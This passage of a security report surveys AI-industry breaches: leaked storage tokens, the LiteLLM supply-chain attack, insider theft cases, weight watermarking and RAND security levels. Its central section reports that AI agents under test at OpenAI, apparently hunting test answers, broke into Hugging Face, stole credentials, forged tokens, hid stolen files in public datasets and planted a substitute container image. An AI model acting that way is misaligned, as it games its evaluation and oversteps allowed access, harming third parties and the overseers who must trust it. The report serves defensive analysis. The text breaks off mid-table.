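After Hacktron's report, and after OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI increased its testing and moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence. Greg Brockman, its president, said the engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues", which suggests that there were other dangerous paths besides the one Hacktron reported.

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would use its models to test its defences. A partnership with Hacktron followed on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Zhang says Hacktron will focus on the connections between OpenAI and outside services.

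Such agreements address a gap in bounty programmes. OpenAI can permit outsiders to attack its own systems, but not a server that belongs to Discourse. A programme limited to the company's own software therefore excludes the kind of route that both start-ups used. A contract can include the supplier, or at least let testers assume that an intruder already controls the supplier's software. They can then check how much access a stolen token would give them without attacking anyone else's server.

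OpenAI also quadrupled its rewards for critical findings, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. The maximum is now nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). That is about 26 times what Hacktron received, but it is reserved for exceptional flaws, so a similar discovery might earn much less. Larger rewards give researchers a stronger reason to report a flaw instead of selling it. Both start-ups are now OpenAI's business partners, so any praise they give its security may not be impartial.

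### Walls between customers

Both start-ups broke into a company's systems through a supplier's software. On a cloud service that runs models for many customers, an intruder who reaches one customer's files may also be able to reach another's. These services often put each customer's program in a container, which has its own files but shares the machine's operating system with other containers. A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system.

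Wiz, a cloud security company, tested this separation on three AI services and published the results in 2024. Its researchers started with the access of an ordinary customer, who is allowed to upload a model or run a training job. In each case they found a way past the barrier:

| Service | Control that failed | What came within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A customer's container could obtain the permissions of the machine it ran on | Potentially, other customers' private models |
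| Replicate | Many customers' requests passed through one shared queue | Other customers' prompts and results |
| SAP AI Core | Internal services trusted requests from inside the network without a login | Other customers' training data, code and cloud credentials |

These tests are older than the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they got closer to the AI artifacts themselves. The SAP failure is the kind that zero trust is meant to prevent, because SAP ran customers' code inside its own network. Wiz reported the problems on 25 January 2024, and SAP finished fixing them on 15 May. Hugging Face and Replicate also fixed the flaws that Wiz reported, so the table describes past weaknesses. None of these tests shows that a real attacker had copied a customer's model.

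Many AI cloud services depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use a machine's GPUs, so a flaw in it can weaken many services at once. In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw that let a malicious container break out and take control of the whole machine, including the data and models of any other customer on it. NVIDIA released a fix that month. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit in 2024, and NVIDIA's first fix for it was incomplete.

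Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had software with the 2025 flaw. The risk was much lower for a company that ran only its own trusted containers than for a service that accepted containers from strangers.

Wiz, which sells cloud security products, advises companies not to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. If each customer's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, a program that escapes its container is still confined to that virtual machine, and an attacker would need a second flaw to reach another customer. Confidential virtual machines provide the same separation.

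### Abandoned model names

Relying on a model's name can also be unsafe. On Hugging Face, the name consists of the publisher's account name and the model's title, such as "SomeLab/translator", and programs often use it to download the model. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after a publisher deleted its account, somebody else could register the account name and upload a different model under the original model's name.

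A similar problem can arise when a publisher transfers a model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so existing programs keep working and their owners may not notice the change. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, a model uploaded there takes precedence over the redirect.

Unit 42 tested whether cloud companies' model catalogues would accept models uploaded under reused names. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers deploy Hugging Face models from their catalogues. The researchers registered abandoned names that were still listed there, uploaded models containing their own code and deployed them. On both services the code ran and gave them access to the environment hosting the model. On Google's service, this was a dedicated container with limited permissions.

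The test showed that a well-known company's catalogue could supply a stranger's model under a name that customers had reason to trust. The researchers deployed the models themselves, so the test doesn't show that any customer had run a malicious replacement. They also didn't reach the cloud companies' own model weights. After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google began daily scans for abandoned models and marked those it found as unverified, to stop customers from deploying them.

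Unit 42 advises developers to pin each model to a specific version, so that a program won't silently accept a new upload, or to keep a copy in storage they control. Pinning the model's hash or requiring the original publisher's signature would also block the replacement.

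## Incident reports of exposed storage, stolen credentials and compromised software

Incident reports describe unplanned failures, so they can show how long a security gap stayed open and how far an intruder got. Authorised testers usually stop once they have proved that a way in exists. Five cases between 2020 and 2026 involved a storage account, a database, a platform's store of credentials, a software library and Hugging Face's internal systems.

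### A sharing link valid until 2051

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub to image-recognition models in the company's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives access to anyone who has it. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token gave access to the whole storage account instead of just the models. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

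To create such a token, a user chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. The user's browser then signs these choices with the storage account's key. The storage service checks the signature and allows whatever the token permits. Azure keeps no list of these tokens, so an administrator may not know that one is circulating for an account that looks completely private. To cancel one token, the administrator must replace the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with that key.

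Microsoft's token was too broad, covering the whole account and letting its holder overwrite and delete files as well as read them. It was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 6 October 2051. An expiry date gives little protection if staff renew a credential without reviewing what it allows.

Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later. By then the link had been public for nearly three years. Microsoft told The Record that the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. However, CPO Magazine's *Data Leak by Microsoft AI Researchers Exposes 38TB of Private Internal Data* notes that the company's blog post did not address whether outsiders had used the access.

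Microsoft may not have been able to find out. Azure records the use of individual tokens only if the storage account's owner turns on logging. By default, it keeps summary figures for up to 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was public.

Write access could have done more harm than the leak because the model files used pickle, so an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran malicious code when loaded. Users could have detected the replacement by checking the files against a hash published on the GitHub page, which an attacker could not have changed with the storage token. Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, where even an overly broad token can't reach private data. It also recommends a type of token that lasts at most seven days.

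### A database without a login

In January 2025, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention for its R1 model, researchers at the security firm Wiz examined DeepSeek's public internet addresses. Within minutes, they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services.

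Visitors had full control of the database, so they could have read, altered or deleted entries. Disk encryption would not have helped, since the database would have decrypted its contents for every visitor. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported the exposure.

The oldest log entry dated from 6 January, but the exposure may have begun earlier or later. DeepSeek could have deleted older entries from a database that was already open, or opened an existing database to the internet after that date. Wiz's researchers limited their queries for ethical reasons, so they didn't test whether an attacker could also have taken passwords and files from the server. They thought this was possible under some settings.

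Recording API keys in the logs is a separate failure. Engineers log requests to trace faults, and a program that records a whole request may also record the key sent with it. A company can guard its keys in a key management service and still leave readable copies in its logs. To prevent this, the logging program has to remove credentials before it saves an entry.

### Credentials entrusted to a platform

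Hugging Face Spaces lets people publish small AI applications. An application often needs a credential for another service, such as a paid model or a private database. Developers can store these credentials as "secrets", which keeps them out of the application's public code.

In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform and suspected that intruders had reached some of the secrets stored there. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company brought in outside security experts and informed law enforcement and data protection authorities.

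The incident affected people who had followed the usual advice to keep credentials out of their code. Encryption gives credentials stored on the platform little protection against an intruder with the platform's permissions, because the platform has to decrypt them for each running application. Developers can limit the damage by giving each application its own credential. If ten applications share one credential, a break-in at any of them exposes all ten, and replacing the credential interrupts them all.

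### How one library can expose many companies' keys

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers through a single interface. It needs an API key for each provider in use to pass on requests, so one installation may hold several valuable credentials.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the litellm library on the Python Package Index (PyPI). FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the package stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters. An installed library normally runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it, so the attackers could also look for cloud passwords and other secrets on the machine, including those unrelated to AI.

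A library also reaches many companies at once. According to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in the month before the attack, an average of about 2,200 a minute. The number of companies was far smaller, since many of these downloads would have come from automated systems that install the same software repeatedly. Some programs would also have requested an older version. But the attackers only had to compromise one publisher to reach everyone who installed the new release.

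VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* (2026) cites the security companies Endor Labs and JFrog, which found malicious code in the LiteLLM packages on PyPI but not in the project's public source code on GitHub. Reading the source code would not have revealed the malicious code, but rebuilding the package from that source and comparing it with the published one could have.

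METU, a Turkish university, told its users in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* that LiteLLM believed the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. A scanner needs to read code but does not need the credential for publishing releases. If a pipeline lets the scanner read that credential, anyone who tampers with the scanner can publish under the project's name.

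The accounts disagree about how long the malicious packages were available. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, write that the attackers published the first one at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the block at 13:38, almost three hours after the first release. It also says FutureSearch didn't discover the attack until 11:48, more than 40 minutes after that release. A company that installed LiteLLM that day should therefore check which version it received instead of relying on the shorter window.

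The malicious package was discovered partly by luck. According to Integrity360, a mistake in its code made it start copies of itself until it crashed a FutureSearch computer. Without that mistake, the package might have kept collecting credentials for much longer. The attackers also interfered with the warning by flooding the public discussion of the problem with automated messages and using the maintainers' accounts to close it.

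The official LiteLLM container image pinned its dependencies to exact versions, which protected its users from both malicious releases. LiteLLM paused new releases, and its *Security Update* (2026) lists SHA-256 hashes of the older versions it had checked. On 30 March, LiteLLM issued a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and a more separate release process. Users who had installed a malicious version still had to replace every credential on the affected machine, because removing the package didn't revoke the stolen keys.

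### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure, the systems that run its public service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) outlined the attack, and its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a detailed timeline on 27 July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the intrusion, apparently to find the answers to their test.

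Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open uploaded datasets and prepare them for display. A dataset can include settings that tell the worker where to find the data. The agents uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the worker's own machine, and the worker returned the files' contents, including credentials. A filter checked remote addresses but not local file paths, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account of the attack by the IT company noze.

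Another flaw made the worker run text in the settings as code, which let the agents execute commands inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face initially described both flaws as ways to run code, but clarified in a later summary that one of them only exposed files. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that summary at length. Blocking untrusted code would therefore not have been enough, because the agents could steal credentials from the worker without running anything on it.

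**From one worker to several clusters.** The agents moved through the network mainly with credentials. From a worker, they obtained the credentials of the machine it ran on, then those of an internal service connected to several clusters. According to noze, a configuration error had given that service's account full administrator rights. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) likewise attributes most of the spread to exposed service credentials and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials.

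According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one production machine. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They used private-network credentials to get around a restriction meant to keep outsiders away from the code.

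The agents also stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens. With that key they could create new tokens that passed every signature check, so Hugging Face would have had to replace the key to stop them. Cancelling the tokens they had already stolen would not have been enough. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

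The table combines the two companies' findings on what the agents read and changed, including details of Hugging Face's timeline reported by Schneier and noze.

| Part of the system | What the agents read or copied | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' models, datasets and applications | Five datasets that appeared to contain security-test problems and answers | No evidence of tampering with public items |
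| Customer records | Technical data linked to searches on the dataset server | None reported |
| Dataset server's internal database | Some of its contents | None |
| Private source code | Four repositories | An edit in one repository, never merged or released |
| Production machines | Credentials and internal data | Programs added by the agents, some with high privileges |
| Published packages and container images | Already public | None: their hashes matched the expected values |

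The accounts of what happened to the source code are difficult to reconcile. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate copies in which programmers prepare changes). OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal and triggered an automated build. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch. Hugging Face may have been describing the repository after the deletion. The released software was unaffected in either case, but the agents had enough access to prepare a change and run part of the build process.

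In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach cautions that findings like these are limited to the evidence investigators reviewed. For example, the lack of bulk copying in the network logs does not mean that nothing left the network. The agents placed some of the stolen material in public Hugging Face datasets. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that an outside monitoring service found 544 objects in two such repositories and retrieved 510, including stolen files. Others could have downloaded those files too.

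Limits on outgoing traffic would have done little to protect files this small, since the 731-megabyte file would take only about 97 minutes to send even at one megabit per second. The agents also sent commands and results through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face itself, so a filter that blocked only suspicious addresses would probably have allowed that traffic.

**Detection over a weekend.** Hugging Face detected the breach when its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected several signals. However, noze reports that Hugging Face's security tools had already produced alerts during the attack that nobody combined or took seriously enough.

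OpenAI dates the first theft of data from a production worker to Saturday 11 July, and the agents controlled a production machine by 19:53 that day. Their last recorded action, according to noze, was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after Hugging Face had cut off network access. They were therefore inside for between 42 and 62 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

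Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs away from outside providers. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days.

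According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the agents' messages. A company that relied on the simple search would have left three-quarters of those credentials active. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, then began replacing others as a precaution, which protects against thefts that the investigation missed.

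The company fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will run. According to noze, it also blocked workers from reaching the service that had given the agents their machine's credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

Few incidents have such detailed accounts from both sides. OpenAI had a reason to play down what its agents did, yet its report describes much wider access than Hugging Face first disclosed, which makes the main findings about the spread more credible. The claim that the agents didn't tamper with customers' public models still rests mostly on Hugging Face's own review.

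### The five cases compared

| Case | Control that failed | How long it stayed open | Who found it | What was exposed or taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage, 2020 to 2023 | Limits on a sharing token | Nearly three years | Wiz | 38 TB of private data, plus the ability to replace models | Token cancelled, then replaced |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Protection of stored credentials | Unknown | Hugging Face | Some applications' secrets, as the company suspected | Investigation with outside experts |
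| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Login requirement | Unknown | Wiz | Over a million log entries, including chats and API keys | Public access closed |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Control over publishing releases | About 40 minutes or three hours | FutureSearch | Credentials on machines that installed the package | Isolated release pipeline |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation of workers, limits on internal credentials | 42 to 62 hours | Hugging Face | Five customer datasets, four code repositories and internal credentials | Flaws closed, machines rebuilt, credentials replaced, faster alerts |

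The damage from an exposure depends less on how long it lasts than on whether someone is actively looking for a way in and what the first stolen credential gives access to. Microsoft's link was public for nearly three years without any reported misuse, whereas the agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to spread across several clusters.

Narrower permissions would have reduced the harm in at least two of these cases. Microsoft's researchers needed to share only a few models, and Hugging Face's internal service did not need full administrator rights. DeepSeek's failure was more basic, because its database had no login through which to limit permissions.

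### Failures that never become incident reports

An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone then discloses it. If N incidents occur, the expected number on record is N × d × p, where d is the chance that someone notices an incident and p is the chance that someone discloses a noticed incident. The record alone isn't enough to calculate N, because nobody knows d or p.

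Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be detected than others. Suppose 100 organisations expose data and another 100 suffer silent changes to their models or datasets. If people notice 40% of the exposures but only 5% of the changes, and disclose half of what they notice, the public record will contain about 20 exposures and two or three changes. Exposure would look about eight times as common even though both happened equally often. These percentages are illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect people to notice exposures more often than silent changes.

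Outsiders can find exposed storage by scanning the internet, which is how Wiz found Microsoft's link. Wiz benefits commercially from publishing such discoveries, so the record contains many failures of the type Wiz looks for. An unexpected bill may alert the owner to a stolen API key. A changed model, however, can keep working normally, so its owner may have no reason to compare it with an older copy.

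Hugging Face's disclosure reflects this difference. The company described its packages and container images as "verified clean". Investigators could compare the hashes of these files with expected values. For public models, datasets and applications, the company said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to alter models, so the apparent lack of tampering is weak evidence of what a saboteur would do with the same access.

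OpenAI's report includes a confirmed case of silent substitution. Beginning on 9 July, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in an internal store of software packages to save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it. OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July, which was triggered by unusual use of credentials rather than the altered image. A machine that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the replacement even if no one had noticed the intrusion.

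## Court records and employee accounts of insider theft and leaks

Employees and trusted customers already have credentials, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had to steal them before they could copy private files. Court records and staff accounts describe a few people who misused such access, or whom prosecutors accuse of misusing it. Some details come from a verdict, and others from a charge or a single witness.

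### Weights passed on by authorised recipients

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The largest model had 65 billion weights. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The files spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to some sites, but other copies kept circulating.

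In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a quantised model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal.

Neither leak required a break-in because the recipients already had the files. So although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed theft, that doesn't mean restricted weights have never leaked.

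A developer can't recall a copied file because the copy works without contacting the developer. Closing the recipient's account only prevents further downloads. Destroying the encryption key (cryptographic erase) doesn't help either, because a recipient has to decrypt the weights to run them and can save the decrypted copy. A licence lets the developer sue the recipient, but it's much harder to enforce against thousands of strangers.

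### Marking each recipient's copy

Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, though he didn't say whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. A developer can watermark each recipient's copy differently, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source. Ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,000 recipients, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The developer assigns a secret group of weights to each bit and raises every weight in the group slightly for a 1 or lowers it slightly for a 0. The developer can then read the mark by comparing the leaked file with the original.

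Quantising the copy weakens the mark but may not remove it. Suppose the developer moves each weight by 0.001 and a thief rounds the weights to steps of 0.05. If the weights are spread evenly between the steps, about one in 50 will round differently because of the mark. In a group of 10,000 weights, that leaves about 200 differences in the same direction, which is enough to read the bit if the developer can repeat the rounding. Further training changes the weights less predictably and can damage the mark more.

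Two recipients can also weaken the mark by averaging their copies. Two random ten-bit marks differ in about five places, and averaging cancels those bits. The other five survive, but they only narrow the search from 1,000 recipients to about 30.

Even a perfect mark can show only whose copy leaked, because someone may have stolen the file from the recipient and leaked it. Marking also gives every copy a different hash, so the developer has to sign each one separately. Marking may deter a customer who expects the developer to trace a leak, but it offers no protection against an employee who can reach the unmarked original.

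### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

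Prosecutors' totals depend on what they counted. Their first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later gave a total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. At trial, they presented 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

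Google had a data loss prevention system, which monitors transfers for confidential material. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided immediate detection by copying the contents of documents into new files before uploading them. A Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). In general, a system that recognises documents by their labels or hashes will miss the same text copied into a new file.

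Limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't have helped either. At a generous 100 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes. Ding had almost a year to send that much data, which would take about three hours at one megabit per second.

The indictment gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Ding's alleged actions | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploads files to a first personal account | None until December 2023 |
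| June 2022 | Receives an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up | None, because he doesn't disclose it |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founds his own Chinese company, Zhisuan | None, because he doesn't disclose it |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploads more files to a second account while in China | Detects the upload and questions him by 8 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Signs a statement that he has deleted all copies | Remains unaware of the earlier uploads |
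| 26 December 2023 | Resigns | None reported |
| About 29 December 2023 | | Learns that he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, locks his laptop, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |

Google logged employees' file transfers, so it had the evidence long before anyone examined it. The search that exposed the uploads came about 19 months after the first one and three weeks after the interview. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. That puts the download after his signed statement and before the search. The statement gave Google little assurance because the company couldn't check it without knowing what he had taken.

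Ding also got a colleague to scan his badge at a Google building on three days in December while he was in China, according to the indictment. Google compared badge records with login locations, but badge records don't show who scanned the card.

On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that Google did too little to protect the documents for them to qualify as trade secrets. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said that some had no confidentiality notice and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

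The indictment contradicts this, alleging that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. The theft convictions imply that the jury thought Google's precautions were reasonable, but they don't show how many people could open each file, because a company can meet that legal test even if its access controls fall well short of least privilege.

Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the former Google engineer's seven economic espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of such evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The charged thefts ended in spring 2023, but much of the prosecutors' evidence about Chinese state bodies came from later that year. Chhabria had told prosecutors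 at a hearing that it was a "real stretch" to infer the engineer's intent at the time of the thefts from that later evidence.

The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months and called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The reported fine is $2,500 in Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing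 secret AI chip technology*.

In October, the US also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### A recorder in an OpenAI conference room

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has yet ruled on his guilt. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television. OpenAI found it on 30 September, and investigators believe he installed it two days earlier.

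The room was for executives and their assistants, and Alfozan had no authority to use it. It had no camera at the time, but other cameras in the building had recorded him nearby about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him returning on 5 October to look behind the television. Staff found a second recorder in his bag that day, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*.

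Prosecutors also cite questions someone asked a chatbot about building and hiding recorders. The questions came from an account linked to Alfozan's spouse, so the account alone doesn't show who typed them.

He allegedly used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing reported by Reuters (via NDTV), he also used it to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The filing says a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. AP notes that the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

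An employee might have permission to open each of these documents but no reason to assemble a guide to the executives' movements, which an AI tool can do in minutes. The tool should therefore search only what the employee's work requires, which may be less than the employee can open. The tool's records can also help investigators, as they apparently did here.

OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in an executive meeting could still record research plans that encryption and access rules protect elsewhere.

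Two prosecutions can't show how common insider theft is, because prosecutors can only charge people whose actions somebody has noticed. Google searched Ding's older records after he publicly promoted a rival company. An insider who quietly passed documents to a foreign agency might never have given Google a reason to search.

### What OpenAI's staff told Reuters

Reuters published an article in early November that drew on five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said staff had been warning senior managers and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

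The sources complained mainly about access to code. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. The sources also said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, which employees often modified.

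In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China’s leading AI lab". Three people told Reuters that he later sent it to some board members, after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which would mean that details worth stealing were available to all staff.

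OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

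Most of OpenAI's reply is compatible with the complaints, because the sources mostly described past practice and OpenAI mostly described the present. Outsiders can't check who could open which files in 2022, and people who lost an internal argument may remember it selectively. In July 2026, Hacktron's test reached the main repository through one employee's connected account, which gives the central complaint some independent support. The article is less reliable on Ding, because it says he stole on behalf of China and doesn't mention the August ruling.

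### Hiring from intelligence agencies

AI companies are now recruiting former counterintelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

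OpenAI's head of corporate security, appointed in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes a former head of the National Security Agency, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join.

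AI companies are also restricting access within their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and enclosed "tented spaces". Most Meta employees can't enter the building that houses the company's Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Access rules can't stop an employee from using legitimate access for the wrong purpose. Vetting and investigation address that problem, but neither company has published results showing whether the new staff catch more spies or how often they suspect innocent people.

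### Open research against least privilege

AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts staff and helps them make discoveries. Researchers often can't tell in advance which colleague's failed experiment will explain their own, so a rule that grants access only for a known need can keep them from seeing the most useful result. Delays from security also have a commercial cost. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

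Secrecy can also make it harder for staff to question their employer. According to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, a thinly sourced account, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed the circumstances of their dismissal and worried that employees would find it harder to discuss AI safety.

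Least privilege limits what one dishonest employee or stolen account can expose, which under open access is everything. Suppose 1,000 employees work on ten projects of equal size. If everyone can read everything, any of the 1,000 could leak a given project. Restricting each project to its own team cuts that number to 100, and a thief gets one project instead of ten. The chance that somebody steals something stays the same, but the likely loss is much smaller.

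The argument for openness is weakest for model weights and executives' calendars, which few researchers need to read. Design documents contain much of what RAND calls algorithmic insights, but they are harder to restrict because engineers open them every day, too often for two-person approval. Ding's job centred on software for GPUs, but three of the seven categories of trade secrets dealt with TPUs. Narrower access might have kept some of those files from him, although prosecutors say his duties entitled him to information about the hardware. A company could let engineers open another project's files after giving a reason, which takes a minute and leaves a record. Google already had a record of Ding's uploads, so a company using this system would also need someone to review the requests while the engineer still works there.

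## Expert threat analysis and the security levels for model weights

Foreign intelligence officers seldom stand trial, so court records contain little about them. AI developers planning for such attackers have to rely on the judgement of people who know how these operations work. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* turned that judgement into a scale of security levels, which later standards and company policies have used.

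### How RAND built its scale

RAND's experts included six national security officials, six specialists from the security industry and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. RAND also searched published sources for real attacks. It listed a method of attack, or vector, if it found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched that it had been used secretly.

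The report lists 38 attack vectors in nine groups, ranging from cracked passwords and bribed employees to a military takeover of the building. Some cost little, and the report mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The list covers only the theft or imitation of weights, so it leaves out data poisoning.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker and five security levels, with each level meant to stop the matching class. Every level adds to the requirements of the one below.

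| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources for one operation | Some of the requirements it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
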